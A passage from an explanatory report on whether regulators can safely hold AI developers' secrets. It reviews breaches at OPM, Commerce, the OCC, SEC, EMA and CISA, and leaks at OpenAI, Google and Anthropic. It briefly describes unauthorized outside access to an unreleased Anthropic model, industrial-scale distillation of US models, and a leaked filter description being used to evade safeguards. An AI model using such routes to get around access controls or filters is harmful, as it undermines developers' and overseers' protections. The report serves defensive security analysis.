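China was almost certainly behind the breach, although the committee avoided saying so. It linked the breach to two hacking groups, Axiom and Deep Panda, that private security firms had tied to China. Chaffetz said only that the attack came from overseas. In February 2020, Attorney General William Barr went further and included the theft of OPM's records in a list of Chinese hacking operations, but nobody has stood trial for the theft.

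Investigators also came to see the thefts as parts of one campaign. In an official timeline from July 2015, obtained by FCW (*The OPM breach details you haven't seen*, 2015), OPM and the Department of Homeland Security treated the thefts of the background files and the personnel records as a single sustained assault. The committee also judged that X1's breach was probably connected to X2's and possibly coordinated with it.

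The files were useful to an intelligence service partly because they could help it identify CIA officers. The CIA ran its own background checks, so a supposed diplomat with no file at OPM might be a CIA officer. The CIA withdrew several officers from the embassy in Beijing after the breach, according to a *Washington Post* report that Krebs cites. A collection of records can therefore reveal a secret that no single record contains, and keeping the reports of every leading AI developer in one office creates the same risk.

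### How much of this applies to AI?

Leaks about unreleased AI models would mostly not do harm on the scale of the OPM breach. A fingerprint identifies someone for life, and a person who admitted to a drug problem in 1990 can't change that record, but launch dates and test scores lose their value much sooner. OPM also held files on tens of millions of people, whereas CAISI's evaluations number in the dozens and California receives periodic summaries from only the largest developers. An agency with so few documents can protect each one carefully and delete many of them soon after a model's release.

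However, the theft of a small quantity of information may be harder to detect. Copying millions of files takes time and creates traffic that an alert security team may notice, but a thief could send out a six-page summary in one email.

Model weights and test answers that contain weapons knowledge stay valuable much longer than quarterly summaries, so an agency that held either would have more reason to worry about a breach like OPM's than one that held only the summaries.

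The theft of the manuals may be the most relevant part of the breach, although it drew far less attention than the theft of the fingerprints. OPM played it down in public because the documents held no personal information, but the committee described them as a roadmap to the agency's systems. The list of security measures in an EU Model Report could help a thief in the same way. The warning holds even if X2 never read the manuals, because a document that looks harmless can still help someone steal something much more valuable.

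The risk exposed by the contractor's login applies directly to AI testing. A testing body that uses outside experts, or gives its staff accounts on a developer's system, depends on each of those people to protect their credentials. The Interior data centre shows a similar risk in sharing information between agencies. If New York's new office passes a summary to another government body, the developer has to rely on that body's security too.

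The intruders could take thirty years of applications because OPM had kept them. Keeping old files is the easiest mistake for an AI agency to avoid, because it can delete reports it no longer needs.

Slow detection could matter even more for AI than it did for OPM. A developer can change its filters once it learns that a description of them has leaked, but until then the thief can use the description to evade them, unless the developer changes them for some other reason. With a delay like OPM's, a warning about a stolen launch date would probably arrive after the launch.

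### OPM after the breach

OPM quickly fixed its most notorious weakness. By June 2016 it had told the committee that all users needed two proofs of identity to log in, that only government-owned computers could connect remotely, and that new software would stop sensitive data such as Social Security numbers from leaving without permission.

Other problems remained in the autumn after the breach, according to the inspector general's findings quoted in *OPM OIG Audit Finds Significant Problems Remain* (Dissent, 2015). Up to 23 major systems were running without a valid authorisation, the formal approval that a system is secure enough to use, and OPM still lacked a complete list of its servers, databases and network devices.

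Ten years after the breach, OPM's security results are mixed. Inspectors general score each agency's security programme from 1 to 5 every year under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA). An agency at level 2 has written policies but does not follow them consistently. At level 3, it follows them but doesn't adequately measure whether they work. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) gave OPM an average of 2.49, which put it at level 2.

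MeriTalk reported that OPM had been at level 3 the year before, but the drop is probably weak evidence about its security. The scoring framework gained a new area in 2025, and the auditors counted an average of 2.50 as level 3, so OPM missed that level by 0.01 points.

The auditors confirmed that ordinary users had strong two-factor logins, which makes it much harder to break in the way X2 did. But 19 of the 55 systems they examined did not meet even the basic federal standard for logging, and poor logging had left investigators unable to say what the first intruders took. OPM also had no finished procedures for keeping an inventory of its data, though it agreed to write them. Until it does, it will have trouble deleting old records reliably, because it may not know that some of them exist.

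OPM disputed some of the auditors' other conclusions, including that it did not adjust its risk strategy as threats changed. It also has fewer people to make improvements. It was set to lose more than 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff, by the end of 2025, according to Government Executive's *OPM inspector general flags top management challenges for fiscal 2026* (2026).

Other agencies have also done poorly in security audits. Auditors found the Small Business Administration below the federal baseline in nine of ten security areas in fiscal 2025, FedScoop reported. The Department of Veterans Affairs essentially failed its audit for the same year, though it argues that the auditors overlooked recent progress (MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance, but Agency Disagrees*). Agencies that do badly get more press coverage, so these examples don't show how the average agency performs.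 They do show that the OPM scandal did not fix security across the federal government.

### Two intrusions at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's security matters more to AI developers than OPM's, because Commerce houses both CAISI and BIS, the bureau that wanted to collect developers' plans in 2024. Foreign governments have broken into the department at least twice since the OPM breach.

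In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, network management software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the intruders used them to break into nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies. The Commerce Department confirmed that December that one of its bureaus was a victim. FireEye, a private security firm that was itself a target, discovered the campaign after it had been running for months.

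In 2023, a Chinese state-backed group known as Storm-0558 got into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response* reports that the group could read some of the accounts for at least six weeks. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board investigated and blamed Microsoft, calling its security culture inadequate. Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) quotes the board's conclusion that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

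The hackers also got into email accounts at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed fourteen months later that AI developers send it their quarterly plans by email.

In both cases the attackers got in through a private supplier, so stronger passwords at Commerce would not have stopped them. A developer that used the same software or email service could have lost its own copy in the same attack, and the leak formula would then overstate the risk the agency added. An agency can still limit the damage from a supplier's mistake if it notices intruders quickly and removes them completely. Commerce's inspector general set out to test whether the department could do this.

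### A simulated attack on BIS

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) reports the results of an evaluation in which the office's staff attacked three BIS networks. The evaluation ran from May 2024 to April 2025, and BIS proposed the AI reporting rule during that period.

The testers assumed that an attacker was already inside or was an employee. On one network, BIS detected nothing, even when the testers tried to set off alarms. That network's computers had no software for detecting intruders because the bureau's security staff wrongly believed that the department was providing it. On the other two networks, BIS noticed the attack only after about nine days, when the testers deliberately did things likely to trigger an alert.

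The testers sent more than 100,000 fake records, including invented Social Security and passport numbers, out of the three networks, partly by email. BIS had no tool to stop them and discovered the theft four days later, while reviewing the incident.

BIS's attempts to expel the testers resembled OPM's Big Bang. Staff disabled the account the testers were using, but the testers had already set up other ways in. BIS blocked one of their internet addresses on one network but not on the other two. When BIS locked them out of their accounts, they phoned the helpdesk, which gave them an administrator's password without checking who they were.

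Passwords were also a problem at BIS. Staff had been given ID cards for logging in, but their old passwords still worked. The testers guessed the passwords for 847 of 6,638 accounts, and 814 of those were the same default that the helpdesk assigned to everyone. They also found that three employees had saved login details for a classified system on an unclassified network, although by then the accounts were inactive or the passwords had expired.

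For companies, the most worrying discovery may have been that the system BIS uses to process export licence applications could not restrict users to their own cases. An intruder with one ordinary account could have read all the sensitive application data.

Because the testers began inside the networks and had help from trusted insiders, the test does not show how hard it would be for an outsider to get in. BIS accepted all 13 of the inspector general's recommendations and said it had begun to fix the faults, so its networks may be considerably safer now. But a developer that had emailed its training plans to BIS in late 2024 would have sent them to a bureau that was then failing to notice intruders.

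### What this means for CAISI

The problems at Commerce extended beyond BIS. In an earlier simulated attack on the Secretary's office, the security tool on its computers missed 98% of the testers' actions, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce's OS Cyber Deficiencies Increase Risks, IG Says*. The inspector general's *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS' Cybersecurity Incident Response Program* attributes this to tools that staff had not configured properly.

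The Commerce Department's department-wide cybersecurity scores were the same in fiscal 2024 as in 2023, at level 2 for identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks and responding to them, and level 3 for recovering afterwards. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) ranks cybersecurity as the biggest of those challenges. Officials in the department's central technology office also reported a 35% staff shortage. In spring 2026, the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) noted some progress over the years but concluded that the cybersecurity programme "still cannot be considered effective overall".

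The Commerce Department's security is becoming harder for outsiders to judge. In January 2026 the inspector general finished a similar evaluation of another Commerce bureau, the International Trade Administration. The department asserted that the report was too sensitive to publish. The public page for the *Evaluation of the International Trade Administration's Cyber Incident Detection and Response* (2026) therefore gives no findings and says only that the bureau reported taking action. Secrecy may be sensible while faults remain unfixed, since a list of them would help an attacker, but it also stops developers from checking whether the department has improved. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General began its next department-wide security evaluation on 15 April 2026.

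Neither of the two published attack simulations covered NIST. CAISI may be better protected than BIS was, and NIST has the expertise, since it wrote the framework on which the inspectors' scoring system is based. But writing standards does not guarantee that a bureau follows them, and CAISI's parent department has a poor record of detecting intruders. Developers have good reason to ask CAISI for the results of a recent simulated attack on the systems that would hold their information, and to send as little as possible by ordinary email until they see those results.

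## Have regulators lost secrets that companies gave them?

OPM lost the government's own files on people who worked for it or had applied for jobs. An AI developer that reports to an agency is more like a bank, drug company or chemical plant, which has to give its secrets to a regulator and rely on the regulator to protect them. Intruders have broken into regulators' systems in all three industries.

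The best-documented recent case involves the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury. The OCC oversees 1,010 banks and branches of foreign banks, and the banks it supervises hold about two-thirds of all US bank assets, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

### Twenty-one months in the OCC's email

From about May 2023, an intruder could read the email of about 103 staff at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), including senior deputy comptrollers and supervisors of international banks. *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) cites a draft letter from the OCC to Congress that put the total at roughly 150,000 messages.

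The intruder used a service account, a login meant for software instead of a person. This account had administrator powers over the email system, so the intruder did not need to steal each official's password. The OCC's public statements do not explain how the intruder took control of the account.

Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, noticed the account behaving oddly and warned the OCC on 11 February 2025. It had traced the logins to a commercial virtual private network, a service that hides where a user connects from. The OCC confirmed the intrusion the next day and disabled the account, about 21 months after the spying began. Investigators from two security firms found no sign that the intruder had moved into other OCC systems, according to the OCC (2025) letter to bank chief executives.

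The OCC told Congress on 8 April that the emails and their attachments held "highly sensitive information" on the financial condition of banks, which examiners used in their work (OCC, 2025). They may also have included National Security Letters, which are secret FBI demands for customer records, and assessments of banks' cyber defences (PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*). A thief could use the financial information to bet against a weak bank and the cyber assessments to break into a bank's systems.

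Nobody appears to have shown publicly that either happened. In April 2025 the OCC was still checking whether criminals were circulating the material (American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web*). The draft letter to Congress predicted "demonstrable harm to public confidence", but that phrase echoes the legal definition of a major incident and is not evidence that a bank lost money. The intruder's identity was also unknown, and a spy who wanted only to understand the American banking system would have had no reason to use the material in a way that revealed the theft.

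The acting Comptroller, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any internal warnings that staff had missed. The agency's audit results showed little sign of these deficiencies. The OCC scored level 4 out of 5 in its security audit for fiscal 2025, far above OPM's level 2, although the intruder was still reading its email for the first four months of that fiscal year. In April 2025 a security firm confirmed that no skilled long-term intruder was hiding in the network on the OCC's own premises, but the intruder had been in Microsoft's cloud. A developer that asks an agency for its audit score should therefore also ask which systems the auditors examined.

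### The banks stop sending files

The OCC first disclosed the breach to the public on 26 February 2025, saying that it affected a limited number of accounts and that there was no sign of any impact on the financial sector. It did not classify the breach as a major incident until 7 April. Many banks learned of it only from press reports that month, and Hood's letter to them came nearly a week after the notice to Congress, according to Sagalow (2025).

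The banks' own duty is much stricter, since they must tell their regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred.

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) responded by pausing electronic sharing with the OCC because they worried about the risk to their own networks (Bloomberg Law, *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack*, 2025). Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citi did not, because it had not routinely emailed such material, a source told Banking Dive. Banks also feared that someone could use the stolen messages for extortion or targeted attacks, according to Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack*.

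Supervision continued during the pause, and banks could still deliver paper or flash drives. In a joint letter to the Treasury that June, four financial trade groups complained that some examiners kept asking for files through the usual channels while their headquarters was still investigating (SIFMA (2025)).

The letter shows that the banks treated the OCC much as they would a supplier that had suffered a breach. They disconnected from it and wanted proof of repairs before reconnecting. Federal guidance tells banks to assess and control risks from outside parties, and the trade groups argued that the OCC was a critical outside party.

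### Did sharing resume?

In June 2025, four months after the breach was discovered, banks were still reconnecting to the OCC, and on different terms. The OCC had provided independent assurances about some of its systems. The trade groups objected that a bank might break its own security policies if the OCC made it reconnect before the bank was satisfied.

By July 2026, financial institutions were again frequently uploading documents to regulators' portals and emailing them, according to SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026). JPMorgan and BNY do not appear to have announced when they resumed.

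The recovery was interrupted on 25 February 2026, when an independent researcher reported a flaw in BankNet, the portal through which banks communicate with the OCC. The agency fixed the flaw the next day, but suspended access to the portal and related systems, including the one for transferring large files (OCC (2026)). Officials spent a weekend reading months of activity logs. They concluded that only the researcher had got in and that no data had left the systems, and access was restored (OCC (2026)).

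This episode went much better than the email breach because the OCC's policy invited outsiders to look for flaws, and its logs were good enough to establish what had happened. The discovery was still uncomfortable, because the agency had asked two security firms to review BankNet and the file-transfer system after the email breach.

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the OCC announced the new terms on 16 July 2026 in their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026). Banks may now identify documents they consider highly sensitive, such as network diagrams, detailed results of simulated attacks, specific security weaknesses and succession plans. The agencies will then consider ways to avoid storing them, including reading them at the bank. Examiners can still take a copy if they decide the official record needs one and their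 superiors approve.

The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Statement on Interagency Supervisory Data Collection Guidance* welcomed this as making clear that banks can keep control of such data on their own systems. But the guidance only commits the agencies to consider the alternatives, and examiners make the final choice after discussing it with the bank.

The agencies also promised to warn affected banks of a breach within 72 hours. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, points out that nobody can enforce this promise, while the banks' 36-hour deadline is a binding rule. The 72 hours begin only once the agency has reason to believe a breach has occurred and has worked out which banks are affected. In 2025 the OCC was still analysing the stolen emails two months after it found the intruder, so many banks might have waited just as long under the new promise.

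### The second cost of a breach

The leak formula counts the chance that someone steals a secret, but leaves out how companies respond. If a breach leads them to tell the regulator less, the public loses some of the oversight that the information was meant to support, even if the thief never uses what was stolen.

Banks have already become more guarded about what they give regulators. Most of the information that the 2026 SIFMA paper covers still reaches regulators electronically, but some institutions show certain documents only on their own premises, describe them only aloud, or decline to provide them. The paper, written by nine trade associations, recommends that banks never share their most sensitive security information externally, including the results of simulated attacks and the locations of data centres. It also argues that the harm from leaked succession plans outweighs any examiner's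 need to see them. Its list of sensitive data includes banks' AI models and the records of how banks checked them.

It is hard to tell how much of this reluctance comes from the breach, because a breach gives companies a respectable reason to withhold information they would have preferred to withhold anyway. SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only* says the 2025 discovery at the OCC and a 2024 intrusion at the Treasury drew attention to the danger. But banks also had other reasons to want lighter supervision. In their 2025 letter, the trade groups counted about 100 requests for information before a typical examination and another 75 to 100 during it, a quarter of them duplicates of other agencies' requests. They also used the breach to argue for fewer examinations.

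Companies can sometimes tell a regulator less without weakening supervision. If an examiner asks for a full network diagram but needs only a summary, the summary works as well and is safer to hold. But supervision suffers when the missing detail would have revealed a problem, and neither the regulator nor the public may ever learn that it was missing.

Distrust can also spread to agencies that did nothing wrong. After the news about the OCC, the FDIC stated that it corresponded with banks mainly through a secure email portal. An adviser told Sagalow that the episode raised questions about other regulators' systems.

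After a leak, companies could withhold more from an AI agency than banks could from the OCC. The law requires banks to submit to examination, so JPMorgan could change how it delivered a document but could not refuse to be examined. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and the early-access scheme under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary. After a serious leak at CAISI, a developer could send its next model late, withhold the reduced-safeguard version, or stop taking part. California and New York can require an internal-use summary, but the developer writes it and could make it vaguer.

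### Earnings stolen minutes before publication

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs EDGAR, the system American companies use to file their reports to investors. A company can send a test filing first to check the format, and some companies put their real, unpublished results in it.

In 2016 hackers exploited a software flaw in the part of EDGAR that handled test filings. According to a civil complaint that the SEC filed in January 2019, a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, took the files and passed them to traders. The traders then bought or sold shares ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million, according to the complaint.

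Federal prosecutors in New Jersey, who brought a parallel criminal case, said that a company uploaded a test filing at 3.32 p.m. on 19 May 2016 and that the hackers had copied it six minutes later. They said a trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares over the next 20 minutes or so. The company published its results at 4.02 p.m., and the trader sold the shares over the next day for a profit of more than $270,000.

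The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 and repaired the flaw, but it did not learn until August 2017 that the thieves might have traded on what they took. Jay Clayton, then its chairman, disclosed the intrusion to the public the next month. An agency that fixes a flaw without investigating what was stolen may leave companies unaware that they lost anything.

Each file was valuable for an hour or two at most, so the thieves had to act quickly, and deleting old filings would not have stopped them. The simplest protection was for companies to leave real results out of test filings, since the SEC did not need them to check the format. Some pre-release information about AI, such as a launch date or an impressive test score, could also move share prices, and a thief would need it only until the announcement.

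Private companies had lost the same kind of information earlier. In 2015 the SEC charged Ieremenko and others over the theft of unpublished press releases from newswire services, which businesses pay to distribute their announcements. The agency said that scheme made more than $100 million in profit, compared with $4.1 million from the EDGAR theft.

### Vaccine documents, some of them altered

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the EU. On 9 December 2020, while it was reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines, it announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. Pfizer and BioNTech disclosed the same day that intruders had accessed documents from their vaccine application on an EMA server. The companies reported no breach of their own systems, so the regulator was clearly the source.

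In public updates that winter, the EMA said the breach was limited to one computer application and the intruders mainly sought data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. The updates did not cover how the intruders got in or how long they had been there. In March 2021, the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* cited unnamed sources in reporting that Chinese spies had got in through a German university in the first half of 2020, and that Russian spies had exploited weaknesses in the agency's two-step login later that year. The EMA did not confirm who was responsible.

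In January 2021 some of the stolen documents appeared online, including confidential emails from November about the vaccine reviews. The EMA warned that the thieves had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that leaked emails showed EMA officials worrying that some commercial batches of the Pfizer vaccine contained a lower proportion of intact RNA, its active ingredient, than the clinical trial batches.

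The proven harm was the publication of confidential documents, which no one can reverse. The attack did not delay the review, and the EU authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 21 December. It is unknown how far the leak reduced confidence in vaccines or whether any competitor gained from it.

An AI agency's files could be used the same way. Its emails about an unreleased model will contain doubts, half-finished test results and questions to the developer. Someone who wanted to damage the company, or public trust in the testing, could publish a selection of them with a few sentences changed. The agency would then have to choose between leaving the forgery unchallenged and releasing the confidential original to disprove it.

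### Chemical plants' security plans

Until Congress let the law lapse in July 2023, US facilities with dangerous chemicals had to report what they held and how they guarded it. They submitted these reports through an online tool run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps other organisations defend against hackers. CISA still held the reports when an intruder broke in six months after the law lapsed.

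The intruder got in through a remote-access device made by Ivanti, a private supplier. Ivanti disclosed serious flaws in these devices on 10 January 2024, and on 19 January CISA ordered other federal agencies to protect theirs. Between 23 and 26 January, the intruder installed a web shell, a hidden program for controlling a machine over the internet, on CISA's own device and returned to it several times over two days. CISA spotted the activity on 26 January and took the system offline.

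The intruder may have been able to reach facilities' chemical inventories, vulnerability assessments and security plans, as well as personal details of people the facilities had submitted for terrorism checks. CISA found no evidence that anyone copied this information. The information was encrypted, and CISA reported that the intruder's kind of access did not expose the keys. It still treated the breach as a major incident because of the number of people and organisations potentially affected, and notified them in June.

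This is the most reassuring of the four cases, although the documents were probably the most dangerous. CISA detected the intruder within days, and encryption may have kept the contents safe even after the intruder got in. A description of how a developer protects its model weights deserves at least the same protection. CISA could have reduced the risk further by removing old submissions once it no longer had a programme that used them.

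### Four breaches do not give a rate

| Breach | Way in | Time to detection | Taken or exposed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC email, 2023–2025 | A service account with administrator's powers | About 21 months, after a warning from Microsoft | Access to about 150,000 emails, some with sensitive details of banks' finances | No proven financial loss; several banks paused electronic sharing |
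| SEC's EDGAR, 2016 | A software flaw in the system for test filings | Months; another year or so to discover possible trading | Unpublished company earnings, taken | At least $4.1 million in illegal profits, according to the SEC's complaint |
| EMA, 2020 | Not officially disclosed; weaknesses in the login system, according to press reports | Not officially disclosed | Vaccine documents and internal emails, taken | Confidential documents published, some of them altered |
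| CISA's chemical security tool, 2024 | Flaws in a supplier's remote-access device | About three days | Security plans and personal data, possibly exposed; no evidence of copying | None proven |

These cases are not enough to estimate *p* in the leak formula, the chance that an agency loses a secret in a given year, because both the numerator and the denominator are missing.

There is no way to calculate what share of companies' secrets regulators have lost, because nobody counts the disclosures that stayed safe. The 157 stolen earnings announcements shouldn't be measured against all the filings EDGAR received, which Clayton put at more than 1.7 million a year, because most of those were meant for immediate publication and held no secrets worth stealing. The right total would be the number of valuable, unpublished documents in the system, which is unknown. There is not even a rough figure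 for confidential reports across all regulators.

The number of thefts is just as uncertain. If agencies discover half of all thefts, four known cases would imply eight in total; if they discover one in ten, 40. The OCC might not have found its intruder if Microsoft had not noticed, and the EDGAR thieves left a trail of suspicious trades. A foreign intelligence service that read the same files and kept quiet would have been much harder to catch. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's watchdog reported weaknesses in how security incidents are identified and resolved (Volkova (2026), in *Fed watchdog flags gaps in security incident oversight*). Two months earlier, the Fed and two other agencies had promised to warn banks within 72 hours, but the Fed can only do so for thefts it detects.

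Counting known breaches can make a careful agency look worse than a careless one, because an agency that keeps good logs and invites researchers to test its systems will find more problems to announce. The count also combines different kinds of events. The EDGAR files reached traders, while the chemical plants' plans may never have left CISA's servers.

The cases are better evidence of how agencies lose secrets than of how often they do. A developer can use them to ask an agency whether one account can open every mailbox, how quickly it found its last intruder, whether an intruder could read the files, and how soon it would tell affected companies.

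## Are AI developers safer keepers than governments?

The extra risk from telling an agency about an unreleased model depends on how well the developer was keeping the secret already. Since 2023, leading AI companies have lost secrets through hacking, employees and simple mistakes. Developers and agencies can fairly ask each other how quickly they found their last intruder.

### Break-ins and thefts at OpenAI and Google

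In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its models. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, and the break-in became widely known only when *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

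Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, used his access to steal confidential files, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages to his personal cloud account. The files described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google combines into supercomputers for training AI models. During those months he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

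In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

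Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge found Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet it went on for about eleven months at one of the world's most technically capable companies, and a trained spy would presumably have done better. Telling regulators less would not have prevented the theft, because Ding took the files from Google's own network.

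### Three lapses at Anthropic

The clearest recent losses of pre-release information happened at Anthropic. On 26 March 2026, *Fortune* told the company that anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve nearly 3,000 unpublished files from the system behind its website. The system made every upload public unless someone marked it private. Many of the files were unused images, banners and logos, but some described an unreleased model, later known as Mythos, as the most capable Anthropic had trained. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed human error and said the files did not involve its AI systems or security architecture.

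Within days, Anthropic also accidentally leaked the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

The early description of Mythos was a small loss, because Anthropic announced the model within weeks. Unauthorised access to the model itself was more serious. In April Anthropic let about 40 companies use Mythos to strengthen their security before any wider release, because it thought the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the plan. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group guessed where the model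 was from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity work, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that the activity had spread further, but it does not appear to have published its findings. The group may also have been able to access other Anthropic models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could end the access once it found the accounts.

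Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), was most troubled that Anthropic had not detected the unauthorized users. He argued that if Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic implied, the company needed first-rate tools for spotting unusual activity. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told *Fortune* that China must already have gained access to the model too. This was a guess, based only on how easily a random group on the internet had done so.

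### A recorder behind a television

In about September 2026, someone plugged a recording device into the back of a television in an executive conference room at OpenAI and hid it in toilet paper. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom OpenAI had hired the year before, of planting it. People used the room to discuss unpublished research and the company's technical progress, according to FBI statements summarised in Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026).

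No court has yet decided whether the engineer planted the recorder or, if he did, for whom. In October a judge ordered him held as a flight risk after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In November the same judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports. Prosecutors objected that the defence was treating their investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Better network security would not have kept the recorder out of the room, whoever planted it.

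### What level of security do developers claim?

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale of five security levels (SLs) for how well a company protects its model weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker the defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Roughly what that attacker might spend |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
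| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang, or an employee who steals | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state hacking agency | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

SL5 would require measures comparable to those that protect nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers considers it too expensive for any single company.

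Google has come closest to stating its level. In its documentation for Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, it described the model as "aligned with RAND SL2". SL2 defences would not reliably stop an employee like Ding, let alone a foreign intelligence service. Google may have improved its security since then, but no leading developer, including Google, appears to have published its level in 2026.

The companies may have a good reason not to disclose their security levels, since admitting to SL2 would tell every intelligence service that it could steal the weights. But without that information, outsiders cannot check a developer's claim to be a safer custodian than an agency. Federal audit scores don't allow a comparison either. OPM's level 2 is unrelated to Google's SL2, because the audit scores don't measure which attackers an agency could stop.

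Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AI companies handle technology vital to defence without the security or oversight people would expect of a defence contractor (Marketplace, *AI labs are becoming espionage targets*, 2026).

### The NSA's warning

On 8 December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" American AI companies' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). Its statement gave no examples. The agency appeared to be responding to reports that the companies had paused cryptography research under pressure from the NSA (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It did not say whether it had asked them to pause the work (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying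 threats*, 2026).

The NSA therefore had a reason to present itself as the companies' protector, but there is other evidence for the threat. *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (IANS, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, that foreign spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively. According to the summary, the spies came from Russia and the Persian Gulf states as well as China, and corporate competitors were also a threat. The companies seem to take this seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from US intelligence to defend themselves.

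### Copying a model by asking it questions

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training a weaker model on the stronger model's outputs. This technique, called distillation, has legitimate uses, but a company can also use it on a rival's model without permission.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk reported that, according to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies called distillation the "critical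 core" of how the companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Keeping information from a regulator does not prevent distillation of a model that is already on sale, because anyone who can buy access can collect its answers. But few outsiders can query an unreleased model, so an account stolen from a government tester could give a rival an early start on distilling it. Distillation on the scale the agencies described takes millions of exchanges, though, and a developer can limit how many questions each tester's account may send.

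### Does one more custodian matter?

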